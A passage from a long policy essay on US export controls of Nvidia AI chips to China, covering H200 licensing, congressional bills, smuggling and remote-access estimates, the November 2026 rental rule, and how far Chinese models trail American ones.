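The example also supports Huang, because keeping imports out doubles the Chinese makers' profits. But Huawei does not seem to charge as much as desperate buyers would pay. The reported price of its 950PR rose by about 20% while the price of H200 servers tripled, so imports would probably shorten Huawei's queue before they cut its income. Huawei is held back by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, and perhaps of SMIC's wafers, and it could not use more profit to buy machines that foreign governments refuse to sell. Huang's argument would be stronger if Chinese fabs ever produced enough for the whole market,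 but by then Chinese companies would need the H200 much less.

Singleton also argues that licensed sales would give China a better supply than smuggling does. Smugglers deliver small, irregular lots without a warranty, which are a poor basis for a large training cluster, whereas licensed sales would bring steady volumes and Nvidia's technical support. He thinks this would train Chinese engineers and speed up the switch to Chinese chips. Lutnick could reply that he wants Chinese engineers to train on CUDA. Both are partly right, because an engineer who has spent years tuning CUDA kernels has skills that are useful on any chip but also a reason to stay with Nvidia.

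### Congress tries to stop the sales

In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the Gain AI Act, which would have let American companies buy advanced chips before Nvidia could send any to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support, and negotiators left it out of the annual defence bill. Weeks later the administration cleared the H200 for sale to China.

Banks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, then backed the AI Overwatch Act. The House version, as introduced, would require the Commerce Department to tell Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could block them with a joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–2 in January 2026. Because a joint resolution needs the president's signature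 or two-thirds majorities in both chambers, Congress could rarely stop a sale that the president wanted.

The measure that negotiators cleared for the defence bill in early December 2026 also aims to bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The H200 is a generation older, so this ban alone would not end the January 2026 policy. It would write into law a limit that Trump says he supports, and prevent him from trading it away in a later deal. The package also includes the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to track exported AI chips, and the MATCH Act on chipmaking tools. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century. The White House helped draft the measures but had not endorsed them by mid-November, according to The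 Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

### Why Beijing limited the chips

China's government has only partly explained its policy. On 31 July 2025, soon after Washington agreed to license the H20 again, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in the chip. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. In January 2026 Chinese customs officers reportedly told import agents that the H200 was not allowed into the country. Neither the industry ministry nor the state planning agency answered questions in November about the stockpile in Hong Kong.

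The security complaint may be sincere, and the Chip Security Act would strengthen it. A chip that reports its location to American auditors gives the seller more of the control that the reliance strategy requires, but it also gives Beijing a better reason to refuse the chip. Still, security cannot fully explain Beijing's resistance, because it lets some H200s in. In July 2026 Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should give priority to Chinese processors for inference. This saves foreign chips for training, which is harder than inference to move to Chinese hardware.

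Beijing also has to restrain its own companies. A company that buys H200s gets all the extra compute, but if Washington later cuts off supply, the whole industry suffers for having neglected the alternatives. Companies left to themselves will therefore buy more foreign chips than their government thinks wise. Beijing still objects when Washington restricts sales. In July it denounced the plan to add the three bills to the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). These positions are consistent if China wants to decide for itself how many American chips to buy and when.

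In 2025 several Chinese companies declined to order Nvidia's RTX 6000D, a weaker chip that complied with US export limits. They thought it too expensive for its performance and hoped Washington would eventually allow something faster. By October 2026 they had largely given up that hope. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 workstation cards, which perform about as well as the RTX 6000D, for more than $35 billion, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. Nvidia told its partners to expect perhaps 5% to 10% of what they had asked for.

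The companies want these cards mainly for inference, where they depend least on CUDA and where Beijing would prefer Chinese chips. The orders are therefore better evidence of a shortage than of dependence on Nvidia's software.

### Whether a seller can hold an unwilling buyer

Washington can limit how many chips Nvidia sells to China, but it cannot make Beijing admit them. In 2026 Washington was ready to license up to a million H200s, but sales stayed close to the much lower number that Beijing would accept. Chinese companies paid triple the price on the unofficial market while 600,000 chips sat in Hong Kong, and Beijing accepted that cost to avoid deeper dependence on an American supplier.

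American policy gave Chinese buyers good reason to doubt their supply. Under the reliance strategy, buyers who respect the conditions keep getting chips, and the threat of losing them discourages misuse. But the H20's civilian customers lost their supply in April 2025 without having broken any condition, and regained it in a trade truce. H200 sales followed a meeting between the two countries' presidents, and Nvidia stopped shipping the chip during a scandal at the company. Chinese buyers could not have protected their supply by following the rules. The episode is therefore a poor test of steady, conditional sales, though any American president could be tempted to use chips as leverage in negotiations.

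A seller could make refusal more painful by offering better chips, such as Blackwell, but if Beijing accepted them, China would gain far more compute. Withholding what China needs to make its own chips would also make refusal more painful, without adding any compute. Khan and Flynn put this step first, and Beijing's own requests suggest that it fears this kind of restriction more than limits on finished chips. In the 2025 trade talks, it reportedly asked Washington to relax the controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needs for its own chips. That same year, it was telling Chinese companies to avoid the H20, which includes that memory.

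## Smuggled chips and computing rented abroad

While about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong, Chinese companies were using better Nvidia chips. Smugglers brought some into China, and data centres in South-East Asia and elsewhere rented out time on many more. Khan and Flynn's plan depends on the supplier being able to attach conditions to a sale. People who buy smuggled chips agree to no conditions, and until November 2026 American officials placed few on renting.

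### How much compute China has

In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, Aqib Zakaria tried to count every AI chip that Chinese companies can use, wherever it is. He estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The last column of the table, which is not his, lists what Washington could still do about each kind of compute.

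| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share | What Washington can still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% | Refuse new sales and support |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% | Catch the next shipment |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% | Restrict memory and tools for future chips |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% | Make the operator cut off access |

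The first row is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD report their sales. It includes about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because they calculate slowly, although their fast memory makes them good at answering users' queries. Many of the Huawei Ascend chips in the third row contain dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, so the row overstates how much China made on its own. The count stops at about the start of 2026, so it leaves out Huawei's output for this year and the H200s that Beijing allowed in.

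Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino worked from demand instead in *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*. He estimated that chatbots, business software, video generators and similar services in China keep about 237,000 H100s busy around the clock. Deployed chips are busy about 55% of the time, so those services need about 431,000. Training adds 128,000, for a total of roughly 560,000. He assumed that only 20% of the chips China has acquired are working at any moment, because the rest are in transit, in reserve or between jobs. Dividing 560,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million chips acquired.

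The two men did not compare results until they had finished, and ChinaTalk took the match as a sign that they were on the right track. The match is weak confirmation, because Corvino thought anything from 10% to 30% was plausible for the share of chips in use, which gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. A figure of 20% also fits badly with a market in which companies pay triple the old price for H200 servers, since they would presumably use idle chips first. If 40% of the chips were in use, the same demand would imply only 1.4 million.

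A more independent check comes from a reader's comment under Zakaria's article, which cites a Chinese official as putting the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). If the official was counting 16-bit operations, that equals about 1.6 million H100s. Zakaria's first three rows, which cover the chips inside China, add up to 1.8 million.

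### How to count smuggled chips

Nobody records smuggled chips, so Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the trade in two ways, from the chips that disappear abroad and from the chips on sale in China.

For the first estimate, Epoch AI collected indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025. Together they allege that about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s, went missing or went to China. Two cases account for almost 90% of the total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company, though the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China. The other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. When Nvidia catalogued the servers at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000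 GPUs.

Epoch AI first discounts the allegations, since some may be false and some chips may have ended up outside China. It then divides by the share of smuggling that is detected. If half of the alleged compute reached China, that would be 141,000 H100-equivalents. The true total would then be about 560,000 if investigators and journalists find a quarter of all smuggling, 1.4 million if they find a tenth, and 176,000 if they find 80%. Epoch AI's central guess of about a quarter comes partly from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and nobody knows whether chip smuggling is detected as often. The full calculation gives a median of 530,000.

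The second estimate is based on the number of sellers, who advertise because selling smuggled chips is legal inside China. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops a month later. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each might handle in a year, about 200 to 12,000, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The total was about 700,000 chips.

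Combining the two estimates gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is closer to the higher estimate because both distributions have a long upper tail. The estimates are not fully independent, because some of the chips that left Supermicro may be the ones reporters later saw on sale in China.

Epoch AI and ChinaTalk differ mainly over which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after the Supermicro case became public. Another large indictment could change all these estimates again.

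By the median estimate, smugglers supplied about a third of the compute inside China but only about 3% of the world's. That is a serious problem for advocates of denial, though it hardly threatens the American lead. Smuggling also harms the reliance strategy more than these shares indicate, because the customers Washington most wants to refuse have the best reason to pay a smuggler. The military tenders McFaul and Bresnick examined were for eight or sixteen GPUs at a time, and a smuggling trade of hundreds of thousands of GPUs can easily fill such orders.

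Legal sales seem to compete with smuggling. Dealers in China sold more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in about three months of 2025, when Washington had stopped sales of the H20. Demand on the unofficial market appeared to fall when Washington agreed to allow H20 sales again, though nobody knows whether it recovered once Beijing began to discourage the H20. This gives the case for selling only limited support, because the smugglers' customers most wanted the B200, which Washington has never offered to license.

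### Training a model on chips that stay abroad

A Chinese company can also use Blackwell chips without importing them, by renting servers in a data centre abroad, for example in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. It sends its code and training data over the internet, and the chips exchange results with one another inside the building for weeks or months. The company then downloads the finished model as a file. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, which an ordinary one-gigabit line can carry to Beijing in a little over two hours.

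ChinaTalk thought the signal delay between China and foreign data centres would probably rule out large training runs. This seems wrong, as another reader objected, because training needs very fast links among the chips, while the link between the chips and the engineers can be slow. The same reader thought Chinese limits on sending users' data abroad were a bigger obstacle, which is plausible for a company that wants to train on its customers' conversations.

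Renting computing abroad grew out of the October 2023 rule. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as demand moved there from China. The largest project ChinaTalk counts is a cluster in Johor that ByteDance uses with the American company Oracle, and it also counts projects by Alibaba and Tencent. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell has cited reports that ByteDance and Alibaba trained models on computing rented abroad.

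The size of the rental market is the least certain number in this debate. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, thinks remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk's figure of 36% is higher and is for an earlier date. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies how much of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

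### How the rules came to allow renting

The October 2023 rule required a licence to send advanced chips to any country if they were "for an entity" that was headquartered in China or had a parent headquartered there. It did not specify whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that only rented it. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Companies reasonably concluded that renting was legal.

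In January 2025 the departing Biden administration tried to control the whole world's supply of AI chips instead, with the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) describes how it sorted countries:

- The United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Britain, faced effectively no limits.
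- China and other countries under an American arms embargo remained almost entirely shut out.
- Everyone else, including Malaysia, Singapore and the Gulf states, got an allowance. A buyer could import about 1,700 advanced chips a year with little paperwork, and an approved data-centre company could have up to 320,000 in one country by the end of 2027.

Trusted companies from the first group could build anywhere except the embargoed countries, but could keep no more than 25% of their AI compute outside the group and less than 7% in any one country. The rule also restricted the export of weights for closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its caps would have limited how much compute Malaysia could offer any customer, including Chinese ones, without officials having to work out who was renting. Chip companies said the rule would stifle the industry, and European officials worried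 about their own chip supply. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration told officials not to enforce the rule, and the replacement took 18 months.

For the most powerful chips, the diffusion rule had moved the 2023 headquarters requirement into its own worldwide licence requirement, so after the rule was withdrawn, exporters asked whether both requirements had lapsed. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese companies might have bought Blackwell chips without a licence through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that the headquarters requirement had applied all along. But the guidance let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had until further notice, and it did not mention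 renting.

### Megaspeed

The Megaspeed case shows how slowly the government could act even when it had a suspect. The company had no revenue in 2023 and $294 million in 2024, and its assets grew about ninetyfold in a year to almost $3 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026). The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June American agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in person. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the same month, and the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation.

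Megaspeed denies breaking the law and has hired an American law firm to count its chips. The Justice and Commerce departments have not announced any charges against it. In six other investigations, prosecutors have charged 17 people over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026).

The case became a political crisis in the autumn of 2026. The New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies believed Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, was passing information to Beijing, and that she had a close relationship with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who is not related to her. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November after reports of an affair. American officials disagree about the evidence against Alice Huang, and the attorney general said investigators had reached no conclusion. China calls the accusation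 groundless. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November, and President Trump said the government had no evidence that he had done anything unlawful, according to CityNews' *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, president* (2026).

On the day Huang returned, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies from Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. They were the first additions since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier, though only after investigators had asked for its records.

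Chris McGuire, who had estimated Huawei's output for the Council on Foreign Relations, complained that Megaspeed's listing left out a designation that would have extended it to foreign-made chips. Because TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, he thought the listing would do almost nothing to stop Megaspeed from buying them. Tom's Hardware disagreed in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, because another version of the foreign direct product rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. The omission therefore matters mostly for weaker chips.

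### The rule of November 2026

A week before the Megaspeed listing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that finally covered the renting of computing power. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, which WilmerHale took as evidence of a split within the government. The rule took effect on 19 November.

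Under the new rule, a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Dividing by the TPP of each chip turns this into numbers of chips:

- about 760 of Nvidia's H100s or H200s
- about 220 B300s
- about 86 Rubins, a little more than one standard rack

A cluster of 760 H100s could complete the training run DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model in about five months. The limit is therefore high enough for research and small models, but too low for training a frontier model in a reasonable time.

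Several provisions make the limit harder to evade. The rule counts "linked data centres" together, so an operator cannot split the chips among buildings that work as one system. It also covers a customer from another country who trains models for a Chinese company, and an operator who bought chips for European customers and later rents them to Chinese ones. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an exporter has to ask the data centre's operator what it knows about its customers' owners, and if the operator will not answer, officials presume the exporter knew the rule covered those customers. Operators already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

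One large exemption lets Chinese companies keep renting any number of chips for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that a user sees, provided that the chips do nothing else and someone reports the arrangement. Shopping sites and video apps are close to the peaceful commercial uses for which Khan and Flynn wanted to keep selling chips. But the same chips could later be used to train a language model, and only the operator is likely to notice.

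The same rule introduced the licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. The law firm Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for buyers Washington has already approved. BIS threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

BIS may have trouble defending its claim that the 2023 rule always covered data centres where a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of the compute. It has invited companies that thought otherwise to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls this kind of claim "contestable", and BIS's own earlier advice supports the opposite reading. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over remote access, and WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a new law. If a court agreed that it did, Washington could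 still control new chip shipments to Johor, but it would have a much weaker claim to control what a Malaysian company does with the chips already there.

The limit applies to each data centre, or to each group of linked ones, so a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s in each of 20 unconnected data centres. These chips would be nearly useless for one big training run but would work well for answering users, since each data centre can serve its own customers. If officials enforce the rule well, it should hold back training much more than everyday use of AI models.

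### Whether Washington can switch off rented compute

CNAS compared owning an Nvidia chip to owning a generator, which keeps running whatever its maker wants. Renting a chip is more like drawing power from the grid, because the supplier can cut it off. If Washington barred Chinese customers from renting chips abroad and foreign operators complied, China would lose about 36% of its compute by ChinaTalk's count, and no one would have to enter the country to cut off access.

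This is the main reason to prefer renting to selling, but there are others. An operator can see who its customers are and how many chips they use, while Nvidia usually learns nothing more about a chip after delivery. Rent goes to American and allied companies, and renting keeps Chinese engineers working in CUDA. The PLA would also be rash to send secret weapons data to a data center that American inspectors might visit. Rented chips stay abroad, so Chinese customs can't hold them up as it did a shipment of H200s in Hong Kong. Beijing can still order its companies not to rent, but to enforce the order it would have to find out whether they were renting.

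Rented compute may therefore be the best available version of the reliance strategy. The new rule lets officials pursue it, because they will judge licences for Chinese renting case by case instead of presuming denial. They could let a shopping company rent 5,000 chips, refuse a company that supplies the army, and withdraw a licence from anyone who misbehaves.

The weakness of renting is that a company keeps the models it has already trained. A cutoff stops its next training run, but the PLA can still use the existing models as it uses DeepSeek's. An operator can count a customer's chips, but it may not know whether they are training a translation program or a tool for cyberattacks, and it loses money if it asks too many questions. Chinese companies can also prepare for a cutoff. According to Singh, DeepSeek plans to train its next main model on Huawei's chips, while other large companies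 still depend heavily on CUDA. If the danger is China's total compute, a rented Blackwell is worse than a sold H200 because it is about 2.5 times as fast.

The 17 February deadline will be the first test of the switch. If many operators apply for licences, Washington will learn much about who rents what, information ChinaTalk thinks it should have had years ago. If few apply and Chinese companies keep training on foreign Blackwells, the grid comparison was too generous.

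### Checking where a chip is

A supplier cannot enforce conditions on chips it cannot find. So far people have done the checking. Nvidia sent staff to inspect one smuggler's installation because the $120 million order was so large, and in the Megaspeed case Nvidia's inventory revealed the gap of about 50,000 GPUs. Malaysia says it will require data centres to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

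For the tracking that the Chip Security Act would require, one proposed method uses the speed of light. Each chip holds a secret key that its owner cannot copy. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than about 300 km per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so for a delay of *t* milliseconds:

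distance ≤ 300 × *t* ÷ 2 km

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is at most 300 km away. Johor is well within that distance, but a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would take at least 17 milliseconds to answer, however good its connection. An owner can make a chip look further away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it look closer. Internet routes are slow and indirect, so the servers have to be fairly near the data centres they check.

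The simplest way for a smuggler to evade such checks is to keep the chip off the internet, but inspectors would then know which buyer to visit because the chip had failed to answer. Had Megaspeed's chips been on such a system, inspectors could have asked about the missing ones months earlier. The system would deter smugglers more if chips stopped working when they failed to answer, but that is very close to the "backdoor" about which Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia in 2025. Chips already smuggled into China might also never receive the software.

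Location checks also don't help with renting. A Blackwell chip in Johor will pass every check even if all its users are in Beijing, because it is where its exporter said it would be. To find out who is using it, officials need the operator's customer records and accurate information about who owns those customers.

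## DeepSeek and other Chinese AI developers working with fewer chips

Chinese AI developers have far less computing power than their American rivals, even counting smuggled chips and rented servers. Yet their best models have usually been only months behind. Opponents of export controls take this as proof that the controls failed, while supporters reply that without them China would have caught up or taken the lead. The argument began in earnest with DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund.

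### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. According to its technical report, the final training run took 2.79 million hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips, equivalent to running 2,048 chips for just under two months. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the run cost $5.6 million. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called this "a joke of a budget", according to Fortune (2026). In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 with further training in reasoning step by step before it answers. Investors panicked, and Nvidia briefly lost 17% of its market value. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's extra training at $294,000.

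DeepSeek's report stated plainly that the $5.6 million cost of training V3 left out earlier research and test runs. The figure also left out salaries and assumed the hardware was rented rather than bought. At $30,000 each, 2,048 H800s would have cost about $61 million. The $5.6 million is a fair estimate of the cost of one training run, but a company starting from nothing could not have built V3 for close to that amount.

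DeepSeek's engineering was still impressive. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, which an H800 can process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. It also set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication with other chips, which made up for some of the delay caused by the H800's slower links.

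### Opposite lessons

Some concluded that the controls had failed, because American officials had withheld the best chips and a small Chinese company had learned to do without them. By August 2025 the White House's David Sacks thought the United States was "maybe three to six months ahead" in AI models, according to Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*.

Defenders of the controls replied that they had barely started to work. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023, and a chip bought that year is still useful years later. V3 therefore showed what a Chinese developer could do with chips obtained through a loophole in the first rule. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, had told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that the ban on advanced chips was. The defenders' argument was convincing in early 2025, but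 it implied that Chinese developers would fall further behind as their H800s aged. Two years later they had not clearly done so, though smuggled and rented Blackwells had replaced many of the older chips.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that efficiency makes compute more valuable. If an American laboratory has 16 times as much compute as a Chinese one, and the Chinese one publishes a method that trains models with a quarter of the compute, both can do four times as much training, and the American laboratory still has 16 times the effective compute. This seems right about the race for the best model, because DeepSeek published its methods. It matters less to a buyer with a fixed need, such as an army that wants a model good enough to translate documents, because more efficient training removes its shortage of compute.

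### How far behind Chinese models are

"Months behind" usually means how long ago the leader had the follower's current capabilities. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier, is a forecast and much less certain.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how much earlier closed models reached the same scores as open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. He compared the best Chinese open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the first publicly available closed model to score at least as high on an index of general ability. That model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had reached that score 64 days before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December no better Chinese open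 model had appeared, so the gap had grown to 93 days. By the same method, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

Other tests give larger gaps. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3, from the Beijing company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), matched the hacking and security skills that the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro with American models in five fields and thought the gap was widening, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. DeepSeek had described V4 Pro as roughly equal to the leading American models, but CAISI judged it closer to one from eight months earlier.

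| Source | Chinese or open model | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 3 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including cybersecurity and mathematics | About 8 months |

Some of the difference comes from the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, which covers 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on tests with published questions and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Håvard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher, said in Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* that Chinese laboratories appear to "teach to the test", perhaps without meaning to. Release dates also matter, because American companies often hold back their best models for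 months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. For this reason, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to Epoch AI's seven-month average.

Most of this evidence is consistent with Chinese models trailing American ones by about six months in general ability, with wide variation between skills. Chinese developers' best moments have been short. Kimi K3 beat every American model in one test of web-page coding when it came out in July 2026, and Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The model ranked third in the world on general ability that month but ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who supports strict controls, wrote in *On Kimi K3* that the model was about six months behind and exactly on China's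 existing trend. He also warned that the "months are denser now", meaning that a six-month gap contains more progress than it used to.

### What scarce compute costs a developer

A chip shortage affects the best single model less than one might expect. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Its more speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, is 6.6 × 10²⁵. The models score almost the same on Epoch AI's index, 148 and 150, although Moonshot used about a ninth to a twelfth as much compute. An H100 working at 40% of its rated speed does about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so 1,700 of them could have trained K2.5 in 100 days. GPT-5 would have needed about 19,000. China has the equivalent of more than a million H100s, enough for several runs of either size, although they are spread among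 dozens of companies.

The damage to experiments is probably greater. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that researchers in Chinese laboratories are less free to try new ideas, which makes it harder to recruit people from American ones. She cites an estimate that post-training, which refines a model after it has learned from a huge body of text, took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. Post-training consists of many rounds of trying, checking and adjusting, so a laboratory with few chips gets through fewer rounds. According to the AI newsletter Gradient Flow, chip shortages also slow the cycle of experiments that produces much of a model's improvement. Nobody has measured this harm well, because outsiders cannot see the ideas that a laboratory never tested.

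Chip shortages hurt AI developers most directly when they serve users. Twice as many users asking the same questions need about twice as much compute, whereas halving the compute for a training run delays progress by only a few months. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot paused new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its capacity, according to Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*. When DeepSeek previewed V4 in April 2026, it charged up to 12 times as much for the large version, V4-Pro, as for the smaller V4-Flash. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips* reports that DeepSeek attributed this to "constraints in high-end compute capacity". DeepSeek expected V4 to run slowly until Huawei delivered systems with the new Ascend 950PR in quantity, the South China Morning Post reported.

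Some of the price increases and usage limits at Chinese AI developers would have happened without export controls. Fortune points out that OpenAI and Anthropic also raised prices and limited use in 2026 because demand had outgrown their chip supply. Chinese developers then did the same, and several dropped their unlimited plans. But an American company that is short of chips can order more Nvidia Blackwells and wait, while Moonshot has to rent chips from a foreign company or find a Chinese chipmaker with spare stock.

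### More efficient models

Developers can reduce the computing power needed to train a model, run it or both. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two methods that DeepSeek kept from V3. One is the mixture-of-experts design, though DeepSeek changed how the model selects experts for each token. The other is multi-token prediction, which trains the model to predict tokens beyond the next one. This helps the model learn more from the same text, and it can speed up answers because checking a few predicted tokens together is faster than generating them one at a time. Z.ai says that its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion weights, matches models three or four times its size.

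Stricter controls cannot take such methods away from Chinese developers. The methods cannot give China a lasting lead, however, because American laboratories can copy any that are published and have more compute to use them on. ChinaTalk quotes Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who sees little reason to expect laboratories with few chips to find better methods faster than those with many.

V4 also runs on Huawei's chips. Huawei said that its Ascend systems fully support the model and that its chips did part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version. DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips. Huawei's part could be anything from a brief final stage to most of the work, so V4 shows that a leading Chinese model can serve users on Chinese hardware but is little evidence that one can be trained on it. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman,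 July 2025) found that developers had trained over 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that the "real benchmark going forward" will be models trained entirely on Chinese chips.

### Learning from American models

Distillation means training a "student" model to imitate the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. The developer sends the teacher a large number of prompts and trains the student on its answers. A good answer to a hard problem saves the student many failed attempts, which reduces the compute the developer needs. CNAS (2026) notes that many companies use distillation legitimately, for instance to make smaller versions of their own models, but calls it adversarial when a developer extracts a rival's abilities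 without permission.

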